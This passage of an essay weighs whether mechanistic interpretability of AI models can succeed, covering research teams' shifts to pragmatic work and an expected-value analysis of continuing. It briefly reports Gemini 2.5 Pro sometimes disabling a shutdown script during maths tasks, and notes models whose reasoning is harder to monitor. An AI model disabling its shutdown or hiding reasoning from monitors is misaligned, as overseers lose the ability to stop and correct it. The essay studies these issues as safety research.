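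Lack of time had already influenced Google DeepMind's team, which announced its turn to more practical problems on 1 December 2025. Smith, Nanda and colleagues planned to test progress on tasks with a measurable result and to try the simplest methods first. They gave several reasons for the change:

- Their own work and other people's had made less progress towards complete explanations than they had hoped.
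- Sparse autoencoders still left out a lot, with no sign that this would change.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret.
- Existing methods struggle with models that reason at length and act over many steps.

Simple methods can sometimes explain a model's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down while it was working through a series of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

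Some researchers who doubt interpretation answered "Maybe?" when asked whether they were giving up. They accepted that they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making advanced AI safe, and said they couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with time. They think networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made little progress on the messy part, which may have no meaning or a meaning that nobody has managed to read.

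In the comments, Richard Ngo complained that everyone in AI safety seemed to have given up, and that researchers who plan around quick results are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries. Darwin, for example, could hardly have said in advance how a theory of evolution would be useful. Ngo later explained that he mostly meant other parts of the field, and that he should have been more precise than "given up". Rohin Shah replied that some people believe many small improvements can greatly reduce the risk. If they are right, they haven't given up on anything necessary for reducing it.

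Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows at once how many of your assumptions were wrong. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

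Gao's best evidence of progress concerns circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a model performs a simple naming task, much like the one with Juana and Kristi. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and it left out the network's ordinary neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but they do this in new models that they train to have few connections. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, but this is a large step.

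Gao also admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, and that full understanding "might not even be possible". One commenter went further and called it unattainable, arguing that AI systems contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and that even a certain answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for approximate answers, the commenter didn't see how his goal differed from the pragmatic one. The commenter seems right that certainty is out of reach, but an approximate answer backed by a detailed mechanism could still be much more reliable than one based on a single direction in the activations.

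### What Anthropic conceded

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change of course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how the components interact. The team has found a complete account difficult to produce, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

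Much of the reason is that other methods are getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. These changes weaken the lesson of the Gemini example, which depended on a model writing down what confused it. If models do more of their reasoning internally, researchers will have to inspect their activations.

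In the update, Lindsey concedes that Anthropic no longer expects a complete reading of a model's internal states soon enough to build its safety work around it. The new work still relies on those states having some meaning. A monitor that looks for unspoken misbehaviour in activations is useful only if those activations carry information about it, and Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

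The update also partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. The team now studies models at several levels of description, which is closer to what they advised than listing every component would be. But they also advised the field to plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability won't work, whereas Anthropic now relies more than before on methods that examine models' internals.

### What would change each side's mind?

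Doubters have a countercharge, which is that believers can never be proved wrong. Whenever a method fails, a believer can blame the method.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from late 2023, one sceptic proposed judging an explanation by substituting it for the part of the model it explains and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The sceptic thought that explanations of large models would need to preserve about 99%. Even GPT-2 achieves most of GPT-4's performance on this scale, because a lot of text is easy to predict. An explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what a small and harmless model can already do. One of the best explanations at the time accounted for 77% of what a single component of GPT-2 did, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

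A defender of the research replied that a 99% requirement would make them notably less optimistic, but they weren't convinced it was necessary. They added that networks might look messy only because of superposition, which better sparse autoencoders could fix. The sceptic agreed that this view was coherent but said it needed a separate argument, because the results so far couldn't support it.

Researchers then tested those hopes, and some of them did change their minds. Smith, Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better than others on unfamiliar data. It mostly didn't, and they moved people to other work. So believers can be wrong about a method and admit it. The wider claims differ in how easily anyone could refute them:

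| Who | Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | A reliable "MRI for AI" will probably exist within 5–10 years | No such tool by 2035 |
| Gao | Full understanding is worth pursuing | He gives tests that measure progress, but no date or score at which to stop |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Interpretability needs most important behaviour to be understandable | They say that a disproof of the weak principle should make researchers consider other work |
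| Smith, Nanda and colleagues | Most additional researchers should work on practical tasks | They would welcome a more ambitious method that clearly works on an important task |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | We should plan as if mechanistic interpretability will fail | They want its record to decide how much support it gets, but set no threshold |

The countercharge is fair against anyone who says only that somebody will eventually find the meanings, because no number of failures can refute that claim. It is unfair to Amodei, whose forecast has a date, so it can be refuted.

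Agnostics can answer every successful interpretation by saying that the next system might be different. To justify assuming meaning in a new system, someone would need a general reason why capable systems have it. The argument from prediction is an attempt at one, but it guarantees only that a system's states carry information, not that they have meaning. An agnostic who would accept no such reason is as hard to refute as a believer who sets no deadline for finding meaning.

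### The cost of each mistake

Whether stopping is a mistake depends partly on how much each error would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable way to read an AI system's states would be worth 100 units if it arrived in time, and that looking for it keeps researchers from other safety work worth 10. Stopping a search that would have succeeded loses 90 units, while continuing one that was going to fail loses 10. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%.

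For the search to succeed, the states must have meanings, people must be able to grasp them, and researchers must find them in time. The value of continuing is

100 × P(meaning) × P(graspable, given meaning) × P(in time, given graspable) − 10

| Researcher | Meaning | Graspable | In time | Chance of success | Value of continuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believer with plenty of time | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% | +8 |
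| Believer with little time | 90% | 50% | 10% | 4.5% | −5.5 |
| Believer who expects alien concepts | 90% | 10% | 40% | 3.6% | −6.4 |
| Agnostic with plenty of time | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |

The believer with little time should stop despite being almost sure that the meaning is there, so it would be wrong to accuse them of doubting too soon. The agnostic has no reason to prefer either stopping or continuing. If AI systems took over enough of the work to halve the effort required from researchers, the agnostic should continue, despite being no more confident that the states mean anything.

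A small trial can be worthwhile even when the full search isn't. Suppose the believer with little time could spend one unit to learn for certain whether the search would succeed. There is a 4.5% chance that it would, and learning this would be worth 90 units, so the trial is worth 0.045 × 90 − 1 ≈ 3 units. Real trials are less conclusive, so they are worth less. But this is still a good argument for the practice at Google DeepMind, where researchers explore an idea for about two weeks and then need a reason to continue. It is also a reason to keep a few people on the ambitious goal, which neither Google DeepMind's team nor Hendrycks and Hiscott oppose.

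The result depends as much on the values assigned to the outcomes as on their probabilities. Someone who expects behavioural tests and simple monitors to catch most problems would value a reliable reading at much less than 100 units. If a reliable reading is worth 40 units, even the believer with plenty of time should stop.
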